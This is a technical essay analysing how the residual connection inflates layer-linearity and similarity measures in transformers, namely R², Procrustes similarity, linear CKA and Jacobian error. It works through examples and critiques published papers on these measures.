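*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fit to score individual tokens. It fits one matrix A to all the tokens at a layer and defines each token's nonlinearity as the length of its prediction error, ‖xA − y‖.

This nonlinearity score partly measures how large the token's update is. With A = I + B, the error in predicting a token's output equals the error in predicting its update u, so the score is also ‖xB − u‖, the length of the part of u that the matrix misses. The formula doesn't divide this length by the length of u. If a token's update has length 1 and the matrix predicts none of it, the token scores 1. A token with an update of length 10 also scores 1 if the matrix misses a part of length 1, which is only 1% of the update's squared length.

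The formula as printed has a second problem. The researchers fit A to tables that they have centred and divided by their Frobenius norms, but they write the error in terms of the original vectors. Suppose a layer only lengthens every vector by 5%, which is perfectly linear. After normalisation, the input and output tables are identical, so the best matrix is the identity. Applying the identity to the original vectors gives an error of 0.05‖x‖, which is exactly the length of the update. Software that undoes the normalisation before calculating the error would avoid this problem but not the first one.

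The researchers use the score to study where models store context. They train a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's vectors, and treat a low reconstruction loss as a sign that the token holds a lot of context. Determiners (such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest losses, and nouns had some of the highest. Across 13 models, tokens with lower losses also tended to have lower nonlinearity scores. The correlation ranged from 0.050 in Llama-3 8B to 0.561 in Gemma-2-9b, with a median of 0.367, which corresponds to about 13% shared variance. They conclude that the tokens with the most context tend to undergo the most linear transformations.

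The same correlation would appear if these tokens received smaller updates. To separate the two explanations, one could divide each token's error by the length of its update and check whether that length alone correlates with context just as strongly. Averaging absolute errors over layers complicates this further, because layers with long updates influence the average most.

In their 2024 paper, Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the errors of the linear fit had a long tail in some layers of OPT-1.3B. They suggested that rare features trigger strongly nonlinear processing on a few tokens, but a few tokens with unusually large updates could produce the same tail even if the matrix predicted the same share of every update. For the same reason, the online demo of *LLM-Microscope*, which uses red for tokens that a layer transforms more nonlinearly, may sometimes mark tokens that the layer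 only changes more.

### A correction that leaves the score unchanged

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied these methods to two models that accept images and text, LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion. Both convert an image into a series of vectors, which pass through the layers of the language model Mistral-7B alongside the text tokens. LLaVA-NeXT uses a fairly simple converter and OmniFusion a more elaborate one.

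They define one linearity score for the whole stream and another that is supposed to exclude the residual. With X̃ = X/‖X‖ and Ỹ = Y/‖Y‖, the two formulas are

1 − min_A ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

1 − min_A ‖X̃A − (Ỹ − X̃)‖²

The second score is called "centered", but it differs from the first in subtracting the input, not the average. The expression inside it equals X̃(A + I) − Ỹ. Since A can be any matrix, A + I can be too, so both formulas have the same minimum and always give the same score. For the toy layer, whose update no matrix can predict, both give 0.99.

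The second formula doesn't divide by ‖Ỹ − X̃‖². Even with that division, it would not quite give the update score, because it normalises each table separately before subtracting, so it subtracts a rescaled copy of the input. When X̃ and Ỹ are similar, the result with the division would be close to the stricter score from the previous section, which measures the fitted matrix's gain over the scaled identity.

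The printed formula is probably not the one used for the paper's plots. Mussabayev and Mussabayev draw different conclusions from the "centered" curves than from the others, which would make little sense if the curves were identical. They also based their software on the framework from the 2024 paper. In the documentation for that framework, Razzhigaev and colleagues describe the corrected function as measuring linearity between X and Y − X. If it applies the ordinary score to this pair, it divides by the size of Y − X and gives a true update score. The fine-tuning results also suggest that the plots used a different formula, because a score that always equals the full-stream score would have started close to 1 and could not have risen by 0.382.

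The documentation also contains an example that would show what the function computes. It compares two tables of unrelated random numbers, X and Y, each with 1,000 rows and 10 columns. The full-stream score should be about 0.01, because a matrix can predict almost none of Y from X. A true update score should be about 0.5, because half of the variance in Y − X comes from −X, which a matrix can predict perfectly. The printed formula would again give about 0.01.

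Even a correctly calculated update score wouldn't support one of the paper's conclusions. Mussabayev and Mussabayev infer from the "centered" scores that layers contribute surprisingly little to the stream in these models, much less than in text-only ones. The update score alone doesn't measure the size of the contribution. Together with the full-stream score it determines ρ, but at a given full-stream score, a higher update score implies larger updates. If the full-stream score is 0.99, an update score of 0.5 gives ρ = 0.14, and an update score of 0.9 gives ρ = 0.32.

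They also report that linearity declines slightly with depth for LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens but is steadier for OmniFusion's, and suggest that LLaVA-NeXT's simpler converter leaves more nonlinear processing to the language model. Larger updates in the deeper layers could explain the decline in the full-stream score, but would not by themselves explain a decline in a true update score.

### Fitting noise with too few tokens

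A more basic problem with the text scores in the same paper is that they come from too few tokens. Mussabayev and Mussabayev analysed 16 science questions, which contained 1,563 text tokens, and each token's vector had 4,096 entries. To predict one column of the output, least squares therefore fits 4,096 coefficients to 1,563 equations. Unless some of the input vectors are linear combinations of others, it can fit any outputs exactly. The full-stream and update scores would then both be 1, even if the outputs were shuffled among the tokens.

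The first layer is a partial exception, because every occurrence of the same word starts with the same embedding, and a matrix must send identical inputs to the same output. But for later layers, high text scores are almost no evidence of linearity. Mussabayev and Mussabayev describe the text curve as smooth for LLaVA-NeXT and jagged for OmniFusion. With so few tokens, this difference may reflect numerical details of the fit, such as rounding or how the software handles directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

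Least squares can partly fit noise even when there are more tokens than dimensions. Suppose the update is noise unrelated to the input. Each column of the update table has n numbers, one per token. Centring makes these numbers sum to zero, so the column can point in only n − 1 independent directions. Least squares predicts it with a combination of the d columns of the input table, which span d of those directions. Noise has no preferred direction, so on average a fraction d/(n − 1) of its squared length lies in the d directions that the input spans. This fraction is the expected R² on the tokens used for the fit, and it reaches 1 when d = n − 1.

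The usual remedy is to fit the matrix on some documents and score it on others, where a fit to noise has a negative update score. For normally distributed inputs, the expected score is roughly −d/(n − d). With d = 4,096, the two kinds of scoring give the following results for a pure-noise update:

| Tokens used for the fit | Score on the same tokens | Score on new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | −4.5 |
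| 21,964 | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | −0.004 |

The correct answer is 0 in every row. Scoring on the tokens used for the fit overstates how linear the update is, and scoring on new tokens understates it, so a large difference between the two scores indicates that the sample is too small.

The second row has the number of image tokens that Mussabayev and Mussabayev analysed. If they fitted them all together, chance would add about 0.19 to the update score of a layer with no linear part. If they fitted each question separately, each fit had only 1,373 image tokens on average, so a matrix could reproduce the image outputs exactly too.

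Razzhigaev and colleagues also define their score by the smallest error a matrix can achieve on the tokens being scored, so some of the fit is due to chance. If a matrix can predict a share R² of the update, the expected score is about R² + (1 − R²)d/(n − 1), where d is the model's width and n is the number of tokens. Chance therefore raises low scores the most, which hides part of the fall that follows from subtracting the input. It also raises scores more in wider models. With 10,000 tokens, a pure-noise update would score about 0.08 in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and about five times as much in Llama2-7B, which has 4,096. If the researchers used the same number of tokens before and after fine-tuning, chance would not create the gains they found, but would shrink them to 1 − d/(n − 1) of their true size.

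Scoring on new text does not remove the contribution of the copied input, because the identity baseline involves no fitting.

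## Procrustes similarity and linear CKA: similarity scores read as linearity scores

The affine-fit R² measures how well a matrix can turn a layer's input into its output. Procrustes similarity and linear CKA measure how similar the table of input vectors is to the table of output vectors, but people sometimes read them as linearity scores. For example, Gahtan and colleagues cite a Procrustes similarity above 0.99 as evidence of "near-perfect linear relationships" between adjacent layers. That figure comes from Razzhigaev and colleagues, and it is actually an affine-fit R². A skip connection raises both similarity scores, and neither score distinguishes a linear update from a nonlinear one.

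### The best rotation

An *orthogonal* matrix Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Procrustes similarity is the share of the output's variance that the best such matrix explains, together with one overall scale c:

1 − min ‖Y − cXQ‖² / ‖Y‖²

For a fixed Q, finding the best c is the same problem as in the scaled-identity baseline, with XQ in place of X. The score is then ⟨XQ, Y⟩²/(‖X‖²‖Y‖²), because a rotation leaves ‖X‖ unchanged. The remaining step is to find the Q that maximizes ⟨XQ, Y⟩.

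The solution comes from the d × d table XᵀY. Its entry in row i and column j multiplies input coordinate i by output coordinate j for each token and adds up the results. A singular value decomposition writes this table as VSWᵀ, where V and W are orthogonal and S is diagonal, with non-negative entries called singular values. The best choice is Q = VWᵀ, which makes ⟨XQ, Y⟩ equal to the sum of the singular values. This sum is the *nuclear norm*, ‖XᵀY‖∗, so

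Procrustes similarity = ‖XᵀY‖∗² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²)

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use the same method to carry vectors from one language model to another. They steer the second model towards a word by adding the transferred vector to its residual stream, and find that a rotation achieves 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. The rotation matters here because coordinate 7 in one model has nothing to do with coordinate 7 in another, so copying a vector across unchanged would make no sense.

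Within a single layer, however, the skip connection gives the input and output the same coordinates. The identity matrix is orthogonal, so Q = I is always a candidate. Procrustes similarity is therefore at least as high as the scaled-identity baseline, which is the squared cosine similarity between the two tables.

If the update is unrelated to the input, so that XᵀU = 0, the score is exactly at this floor. Then XᵀY = XᵀX, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the best rotation is the identity. The score is ‖X‖²/‖Y‖² = 1 − ρ², and all of it comes from the copy. In the toy layer, for example, the Procrustes similarity is 400/404 = 0.990.

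If a paper reports the square root of this quantity, the guaranteed minimum score for a given update ratio is higher. Any update ratio up to 0.14 then guarantees a score of at least 0.99, compared with up to 0.10 for the squared version. The square root can also exceed the affine-fit R², as it does for the toy layer (0.995 against 0.990).

### Why the update has a separate Procrustes score

The two affine fits leave the same error because A can be any matrix, and so can A − I. This argument fails for Procrustes similarity because if A is a rotation, A − I is usually not one, even after rescaling.

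A two-dimensional layer that flips the sign of the second coordinate turns (a, b) into (a, −b). This is a reflection, so the full-stream Procrustes similarity is 1. The update is (0, −2b), so it maps (1, 0) to zero, which no rotation or reflection can do. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the Procrustes similarity between input and update is only 0.5, although the update is an exactly linear function of the input.

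Subtracting the input can also raise the score when the update is smaller than the output, which is impossible with the affine-fit R². For example, if a layer adds (a, −b) to its input (a, b), the output is (2a, 0). The update is a reflection of the input and scores 1, while the full stream scores 0.5, and the update ratio is 0.71.

Both layers are exactly linear, yet each has one Procrustes score of 0.5. A low score shows that a rotation fits badly, but some other matrix might still fit well. A high full-stream score shows that a matrix can approximate the output, since a rotation is a matrix. As with R², though, that matrix may do little more than copy the input.

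### Linear CKA and what it ignores

Linear CKA doesn't fit a map at all. The n × n table XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of token vectors, so it records which tokens a model represents as similar. CKA compares this table with the corresponding one for the output by treating each as a long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

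*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced linear CKA for comparing neural networks. The second form takes less computation when there are more tokens than dimensions. The word "linear" in the name refers to comparing tokens with plain inner products, not to a property of the layer.

CKA doesn't change if we rotate either table or multiply it by a constant. It does change if we stretch some directions more than others, which Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that an index that is unchanged by all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples. They also argued that the relative size of directions is informative, because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components.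 In a test on ten small image networks that differed only in their starting weights, CKA matched layers to their counterparts in the other networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for linear regression.

This sensitivity to stretching is useful for finding corresponding layers, but a linearity score has to give 1 to every layer of the form Y = XA, however unevenly A stretches the input, and CKA does not. Suppose the input has 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and a layer multiplies one of them by 10 without changing the rest. The layer is exactly linear, but its CKA is 0.20. The toy layer, whose update has no linear part, has a CKA of 0.99.

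*Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which uses CKA to compare the parallel streams of a modified transformer, wrongly describes it as invariant to invertible linear transformations and cites Kornblith and colleagues, who argue against this invariance. If CKA were invariant in this way, every invertible linear layer would score 1. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), which compares separately trained copies of the same model, describes the invariances correctly and warns that CKA can underestimate similarity when two copies differ by a transformation more general than those it is invariant to.

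CKA also has a chance level above zero. Gahtan and colleagues obtained a CKA of 0.093 between unrelated random tables with 10,000 rows and 1,024 columns. For such tables with n rows and d columns, the expected value is about d/(n + d), so with 4,096 columns it would be about 0.29. Murphy and Brostow use a debiased version of CKA that corrects for this.

### How a small update changes CKA

To find out how much of a CKA score comes from the copy, we can substitute Y = X + U into the output's table of inner products:

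YYᵀ = XXᵀ + (XUᵀ + UXᵀ) + UUᵀ

When the update is small, the last term is much smaller than the one in brackets, because it contains U twice. Call the bracketed term D. CKA is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and, approximately, XXᵀ + D. The part of D that is parallel to XXᵀ makes the table longer or shorter without turning it. The perpendicular part, D⊥, turns it by an angle of about ‖D⊥‖/‖XXᵀ‖. Since the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2,

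1 − CKA ≈ ½ ‖D⊥‖² / ‖XXᵀ‖²

The similarity score's shortfall from 1 is proportional to the square of the update's size, so halving every update cuts the shortfall to a quarter. The same is true of 1 − R², which is proportional to ρ².

For an update that is unrelated to the input, the formula simplifies. Let λᵢ be the variance of the input along its i-th principal direction, and εᵢ the variance of the update along the same direction. Then

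1 − CKA ≈ Σ λᵢεᵢ / Σ λᵢ²

If the input varies equally in all directions, the right-hand side is ‖U‖²/‖X‖², which is close to ρ² when the update is small. For the toy layer, this is 4/400 = 0.01, and the exact shortfall is 0.00995.

If the update is exactly linear, U = XB, then D = X(B + Bᵀ)Xᵀ. A uniform rescaling of the input makes D parallel to XXᵀ, and a small rotation, for which Bᵀ = −B, makes D zero. Neither these updates nor a combination of them lowers CKA at this order of approximation. Every other linear update lowers it, and a nonlinear update can too. A CKA of 0.97 could therefore mean that the layer added something no linear map can predict from its input, or that it stretched its input unevenly.

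Gahtan and colleagues show that in a stack of equally large, uncorrelated updates, the CKA between layers i and j is i/j, where i is the earlier layer. For adjacent layers ℓ − 1 and ℓ, CKA and Procrustes similarity both equal 1 − 1/ℓ, the same as the full-stream R². When they simulated 32-layer stacks of unrelated updates added to an initial state, the average CKA between adjacent layers ranged from 0.911 to 0.9999, depending on the scale of the updates.

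They measured the same average in sixteen language models, after taking the mean of the token vectors in each of 10,000 passages. The average ranged from 0.856 in Pythia-160M to 0.988 in two of the OLMo-2 models. A stack of completely unpredictable updates can produce values at least this high.

### One large direction can outweigh ninety-nine small ones

The formula for unrelated updates has λᵢ in the numerator, so the same amount of noise lowers CKA more if it falls along a direction in which the input varies a lot. Kornblith and colleagues show that this weighting applies to CKA in general. CKA compares every principal direction of one table with every principal direction of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two variances. When a direction has about the same variance in both tables, its weight is roughly that variance squared.

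For example, suppose the input has 100 uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100 and the other 99 with variance 1. The large direction has about half the total variance (100 out of 199). Squaring the variances gives it 99% of the weight (10,000 out of 10,099).

Now let a layer add independent noise with variance 1 to each of the 99 small directions. The output has variance 100 in the large direction and 2 in each of the others, and XᵀY is the same as XᵀX because the noise is unrelated to the input. Leaving out the number of tokens, which cancels, this gives

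CKA = 10,099 / (√10,099 × √(100² + 99 × 2²)) = 0.986

No matrix can predict the noise, so the update score is 0. The affine-fit R² is 1 − 99/298 = 0.668. Noise makes up half of the variance in 99 of the layer's 100 output directions, but CKA has fallen by only 0.014.

The next table compares this layer with two others whose updates have the same total variance, 99:

| Update | Affine-fit R² | Update score | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA |
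|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise spread over the 99 small directions | 0.668 | 0 | 0.668 | 0.986 |
| Noise in the large direction only | 0.668 | 0 | 0.668 | 0.504 |
| Doubling of the 99 small directions | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.961 |

Moving the noise into the large direction almost halves CKA, although the layer is no less linear by the other measures. The third layer is exactly linear, but it has a lower CKA than the first layer, whose update has no linear part.

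Very long token vectors can have a similar effect. R² weights a token by its squared length. In CKA, a token's inner product with itself is its squared length, and the score squares it again, so this term grows with the fourth power of length. At its peak in Pythia-410m, the first token is 42 times as long as the others, so this term counts about 3.1 million times as much as an ordinary token's, compared with 1,764 times in R².

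The high scores of real models come from more than one direction. Gahtan and colleagues repeated their measurements after removing the largest principal component from every layer. They summarise the CKA between all pairs of layers as an *effective depth*, which is 1 if all layers have the same representation (up to rotation and scale) and equals the number of layers if they are all unrelated. Even without the largest component, all sixteen models had a lower effective depth than the stack of uncorrelated updates, meaning that their layers were more similar. The 100-to-1 example is therefore too extreme to represent a whole language model, at least for vectors averaged over passages. But at a single layer, a small change in CKA can still hide a large change in the smaller directions.

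### Experiments on the skip connection itself

If layers are similar because residual connections copy activations forward, the similarity should appear just after each addition and disappear inside the blocks. Kornblith and colleagues saw this pattern in a 62-layer residual network for image recognition. Their map of the CKA between all pairs of layers looked like a grid, because activations recorded just after an addition resembled one another and activations from inside the blocks did not. They attributed the grid to the architecture.

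Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, went further and removed the skip connection from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. First they divided the length of the vector on the skip connection by the length of what attention or the feed-forward block added to it. The ratios were higher throughout than in a residual network without attention, so the copy made up more of the sum. They also varied by token. In the first half of the network, the skip connection mostly preserved the special token that the classifier reads at the end, while the patch tokens changed a lot. In the second half, it mostly preserved the patch tokens, while the special token changed a lot.

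They then trained new models in which one block had no skip connections, and varied which block it was. The similarity map split in two at that block. Layers before it still resembled each other, as did layers after it, but layers on opposite sides of it had very little similarity.

Performance fell by only 4% when the affected block was in the middle of the network, so a block can evidently pass on most of the information that later layers need about the image even when CKA between the two halves of the network is low. The experiment provides strong evidence that the skip connections caused the similarity, but little evidence about linearity, since the block without a skip connection could have had a low CKA because it was nonlinear or because it was linear and stretched its input unevenly. The block also learned different weights than it would have with a skip connection, so this is not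 the same as subtracting the input from an existing layer's output.

*Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) tested whether skip connections also stop layers from rotating their input. The researchers trained two nine-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with skip connections and one without, and compared each layer with the final layer. CKA tracked both the cosine similarity between the vectors and the accuracy of the final classifier when applied to earlier layers, but only in the network with skip connections. Jiang and colleagues explain that a network without them can rotate its vectors from layer to layer, which lowers the cosine similarity but not CKA. A skip connection ties a layer's output to the coordinates of its input.

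If they are right, the best rotation for a transformer layer should be close to the identity, and the layer's Procrustes similarity should be close to the minimum set by the copy. Their evidence for transformers is indirect. In a small vision transformer, cosine similarity and CKA followed the same trend across layers, but a copy raises both scores, so the scores could agree even if some rotation remained. Reporting each layer's Procrustes similarity next to its squared cosine similarity would show whether they are right, because the difference between the two scores is exactly what the rotation adds.

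These experiments used image models, most of them small by current standards. Gahtan and colleagues later provided evidence from language models that a network can get high CKA scores without learning anything. They compared nine trained models with untrained versions that had the same architecture and random weights. Effective depth divided by the number of layers never differed by more than 0.018 between the two versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was 0.046 after training and 0.035 with random weights, so the untrained model's layers were more similar to each other.

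They also weakened the skip connection in a 12-layer language model by shrinking the copy before each addition. Mild reductions left the effective depth unchanged. Only large reductions raised it substantially, and these also prevented the model from training properly. This is weaker evidence that copying contributes to the similarity than the vision transformer experiment, because a model that fails to train may have dissimilar layers for other reasons. Mild reductions unsurprisingly had no effect, since CKA ignores overall scale and the copy can shrink considerably before the update is large by comparison.

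One could instead calculate CKA between the input and the update without changing the model. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) did roughly this for vision transformers, comparing the vectors on the skip connection with the output of attention. In models trained on image labels or captions, the two sets of vectors were similar in the early layers but very different in the middle and later layers. In DINO and MoCo, two models trained without labels, they stayed similar throughout.

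This comparison removes the copy and reveals differences between models that share an architecture, but it doesn't measure linearity. In the third row of the table above, the update is an exact linear function of the input, since it copies the 99 small directions and leaves out the large one, yet its CKA with the input is only 0.10. The low scores of the label-trained models could also mean that attention picked out directions in which the stream varies little, or that it brought in information from other patches.

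### High similarity as a fact about copying

One could defend these scores by arguing that the similarity is real, even if a skip connection is responsible for it. If CKA is 0.98, the layer's input and output arrange the tokens in almost the same way, and later layers receive nearly what this layer received.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the similarity comes from the residual connection. Jiang and colleagues use the similarity between layers to let a model stop early, by applying its final classifier to an intermediate layer. This works to the extent that the intermediate vectors resemble the final ones. Gahtan and colleagues measure the residual stream rather than the updates because later layers receive the stream. They warn that high similarity is not evidence that the layers compute little of importance, and they do not propose using their score to decide which layers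 to remove.

Reading these scores as measures of linearity wrongly attributes the similarity to the layer's computation, when it comes from the residual connection copying the input to the output. A layer that adds nothing has a CKA and a Procrustes similarity of exactly 1, and any update can only lower them unless it merely rotates or rescales the stream. The scores measure how similar the output remains to the input, which depends on the size and direction of the update. They don't measure whether the update is linear, because a linear update can lower them more than a nonlinear one does.

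Researchers can show how much of a similarity score comes from copying by also reporting what copying alone would score. Murphy and Brostow do this in a comparison of 23 language models. For each of 1,456 words, they find the direction in a model's residual stream that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then use CKA to compare how these directions are arranged in different models. Late in the network, the average score for models from different families is 0.78. If all the remaining layers only copied their input, each direction would be the vector that the model uses to score the word at its output, and the average would be 0.64. The remaining layers therefore account for a gain of 0.14, which is more informative than the 0.78 alone.

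For a single layer, copying alone would always score 1, so another control is needed. One option is to shuffle the updates among the tokens before adding them back to the input. This keeps the size of the updates and the directions in which they vary, but separates them from the tokens that produced them. In the first row of the table, where the update is noise, shuffling would leave CKA at 0.986. In the third row, it would raise CKA from 0.961 to 0.986. CKA depends on the update only through UᵀU, which shuffling preserves, and XᵀU, which it reduces to roughly zero. A rise or fall in CKA would therefore show that the update has some linear part, but not how large it is.

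## Jacobian approximation error: linearity near a single input

R², Procrustes similarity and CKA compare whole tables of tokens, while Jacobian approximation error tests a layer at one input. It measures how well the layer's best linear approximation near that input predicts the effect of changing the input. The residual connection's copy of the input usually makes the layer look more linear by this measure too, but how much depends on how strongly the update responds to the change, not on how large the update is.

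### One error, two denominators

The *Jacobian* of a function at an input x is its matrix of partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. Researchers usually change one token's vector and hold the others fixed, which gives a d × d matrix. For a layer f(x) = x + g(x), the derivative of the copied x is the identity matrix, so

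J = I + J_g

where J_g is the Jacobian of the update. (Vectors are columns in this section, so matrices multiply them from the left.)

Suppose we add a perturbation δ to the input. The layer's true response is f(x + δ) − f(x), and the Jacobian predicts Jδ. The relative approximation error is

‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − Jδ‖ / ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

Let Δg be the change in the update, g(x + δ) − g(x). The true response is then δ + Δg, and the prediction is δ + J_gδ. Subtracting one from the other cancels δ and leaves Δg − J_gδ, which is also the error in predicting how the update changes. As with R², the layer and its update have the same absolute error and different denominators:

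error for the layer = ‖Δg − J_gδ‖ / ‖δ + Δg‖

error for the update = ‖Δg − J_gδ‖ / ‖Δg‖

The layer's error is therefore the update's error times ‖Δg‖/‖δ + Δg‖, which we call the *response ratio*. If Δg is a tenth as long as δ, the response ratio is between 0.09 and 0.11, so a layer error of 5% means an update error of 45% to 55%.

A one-dimensional example is the layer f(x) = x + 0.1·tanh(5x) at x = 0, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The update, 0.1·tanh(5x), has slope 0.5 at zero, so the layer's slope is 1.5. For an input change of δ = 0.5, the Jacobian predicts a response of 0.75, but the true response is 0.5 + 0.1·tanh(2.5) ≈ 0.599. The error of 0.151 is 25% of the layer's response and 153% of the update's response of 0.099.

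An update error above 1 means that the Jacobian is less accurate than assuming the update doesn't change. That assumption gives f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ, which is the local version of the identity baseline. This baseline's update error is always 1, and its layer error is the response ratio, which is 0.16 here. The Jacobian's layer error is higher, at 0.25, even though that value looks moderate by itself.

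| Perturbation δ | Layer error | Update error | Layer error of the identity baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.53 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 9.0 | 0.05 |

Removing the identity can also lower the relative error. This happens when the update cancels so much of the perturbation that δ + Δg is shorter than Δg, or equivalently when ⟨δ, Δg⟩ is below −½‖δ‖².

### Step size and direction

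As the perturbation shrinks, the part of the response that the Jacobian misses typically shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, while the response shrinks in proportion to it, so halving the perturbation roughly halves the relative error. An error of 5% is therefore hard to interpret without the perturbation size. At large perturbations, the identity makes the failure of the approximation harder to see. In the tanh example, the layer error never rises above 0.5, while the update error grows without limit.

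The right step size depends on the purpose. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) tracks rounding errors through a model by multiplying the error at each layer by I + F, where F is the Jacobian of the update. The formula includes the identity because the skip connection also carries rounding errors forward. A linear approximation is reasonable here because rounding errors are tiny. Predicting the effect of a steering vector requires the approximation to hold over a much larger step.

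The error also depends on the direction of δ. Normalisation removes a vector's length, so a feed-forward block's output barely changes when δ points along x, and both Δg and J_gδ are practically zero. The error for the block together with its skip connection is then zero, and the error for the update is zero divided by zero, so this perturbation doesn't test the block's linearity.

Random perturbations are convenient, but they don't represent the updates that layers typically make. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) examined what each layer of Llama 3.1 8B adds to the stream, which has 4,096 dimensions. In layers 4 to 20, the first 500 to 800 principal components explain 80% of the variance in these updates. A random perturbation would have on average only 12% to 20% of its squared length in those directions, so it mostly tests a layer's response to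 changes that the preceding layer rarely makes.

### Linear near every input, but not across inputs

Networks that use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are the clearest example of how local linearity can coexist with a poor overall linear fit. As long as the same units stay above zero, the network is a fixed affine map, and its Jacobian predicts every change in output exactly. When a change in the input switches some units on or off, the Jacobian changes.

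The layer f(x) = x + 0.1|x| is a small ReLU network, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1.1 for positive inputs and 0.9 for negative ones, so the Jacobian error is zero for any perturbation that doesn't change the input's sign. But if the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight line through |x| is flat, so the update score is 0, while the full-stream R² is 0.998.

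Conversely, a linear map can fit an update well across many inputs even when the Jacobian at one input predicts changes poorly. The update g(x) = 0.5x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is a straight line plus a small, rapid oscillation. Over the same inputs, a linear fit explains more than 99.9% of its variance. At x = 0, however, the oscillation raises the slope to 10.5. For δ = 0.1, the Jacobian therefore predicts a change of 1.05, while the true change is 0.045.

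Attention brings in information from other tokens, which can lower a fitted R², but the Jacobian test holds those tokens fixed and measures only how the output changes with the token's own vector. A layer that moves a lot of information between tokens could therefore have both a low update R² and a low Jacobian error.

If a layer's Jacobian were the same at every input, the layer would be affine, so comparing Jacobians across inputs is one way to connect local and global linearity. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared whole-layer Jacobians, which include the identity term from the residual connection. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they sampled 50 Jacobians for different prompts and compared the directions in which the outputs vary most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity reached about 0.8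 in early and late layers and was lower in intermediate layers, where it was around 0.5 for prompts about a single concept.

The identity probably inflates this score less than it would inflate a comparison of whole matrices, because it stretches all directions equally. A bigger problem is that the score uses only output directions. Two matrices that respond to perpendicular inputs, but send them to the same output direction, would score 1. A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that one Jacobian could replace another.

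Skifstad and colleagues also tested the approximation by using it to steer a model. They calculated one Jacobian per layer at an average activation and used this fixed set to plan small corrections towards a target. The steered activations stayed close to the intended path, but this is weak evidence of linearity for two reasons. First, the controller measures and corrects the remaining deviation at each layer, which can compensate for bad predictions. Second, the researchers divided the deviation by the length of the activations, not the perturbation. If a perturbation is 5% as long as the activation, an approximation that misses the whole response to it could still have an error of only about 5% on this scale.

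The steering results suggest that the Jacobians contain useful information. In Llama-3-8B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 5.14% to 0.12%, compared with 0.66% for a controller that used the same kind of target without Jacobians. Replacing every Jacobian with the identity in the same controller would better isolate J_g's contribution. Linearisation errors were larger on prompts unlike those used to calculate the Jacobians, such as Japanese text and jailbreak attempts, but the steering remained stable.

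### Singular values near 1

The singular values of a layer's Jacobian are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. The identity alone can make them close to 1, so values near 1 don't show that the layer is simple. If the largest singular value of the update's Jacobian, J_g, is s, then all the singular values of I + J_g lie between 1 − s and 1 + s. With s = 0.1, they lie between 0.9 and 1.1, regardless of the other properties of J_g.

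Singular values describe the Jacobian at one input, so they don't measure nonlinearity, which is a change in the Jacobian between inputs. A fixed matrix is linear even if its singular values are 0.01 and 100. The layer x + 0.1|x| has slopes of 0.9 and 1.1, both close to 1, but its update, 0.1|x|, has no linear part over inputs distributed symmetrically around zero.

In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) studied residual networks for image recognition and removed the identity from each block's Jacobian, leaving J_g. They found that the leading singular directions of J_g align between blocks, and that its largest singular value shrinks with depth. In one network, after the first few blocks, this value was close to 1/i at block i. It would be about 0.1 at block 10, so if the skip connections carry an unchanged copy, the full Jacobian's singular values would all be within about 10% of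 1. The alignment disappeared in networks trained without skip connections, so it depends on them. However, the copy doesn't produce the alignment directly, because Li and Papyan had already excluded the copy's contribution.

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) applies a similar analysis to more than 30 language models, again excluding the identity term. The leading singular directions of J_g align across layers in trained models but not in untrained ones, and models with stronger alignment tend to score higher on benchmarks.

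Aubry and colleagues also report that "linearity" increases with training, but they use the word to mean how straight a token's path through the layers is. They rescale every update to length 1, add them up, and divide the number of layers by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1, and less straight paths score higher. The average was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. In a 32-layer model, updates at right angles to each other would score √32 ≈ 5.7, so a score of 4.25 would still be far from a straight line. Even a straight path wouldn't show that the layers are linear. The path stays straight if the layers always push tokens in the same direction, even when the distance depends nonlinearly on the input, and it bends if a layer rotates every vector, which is a linear operation.

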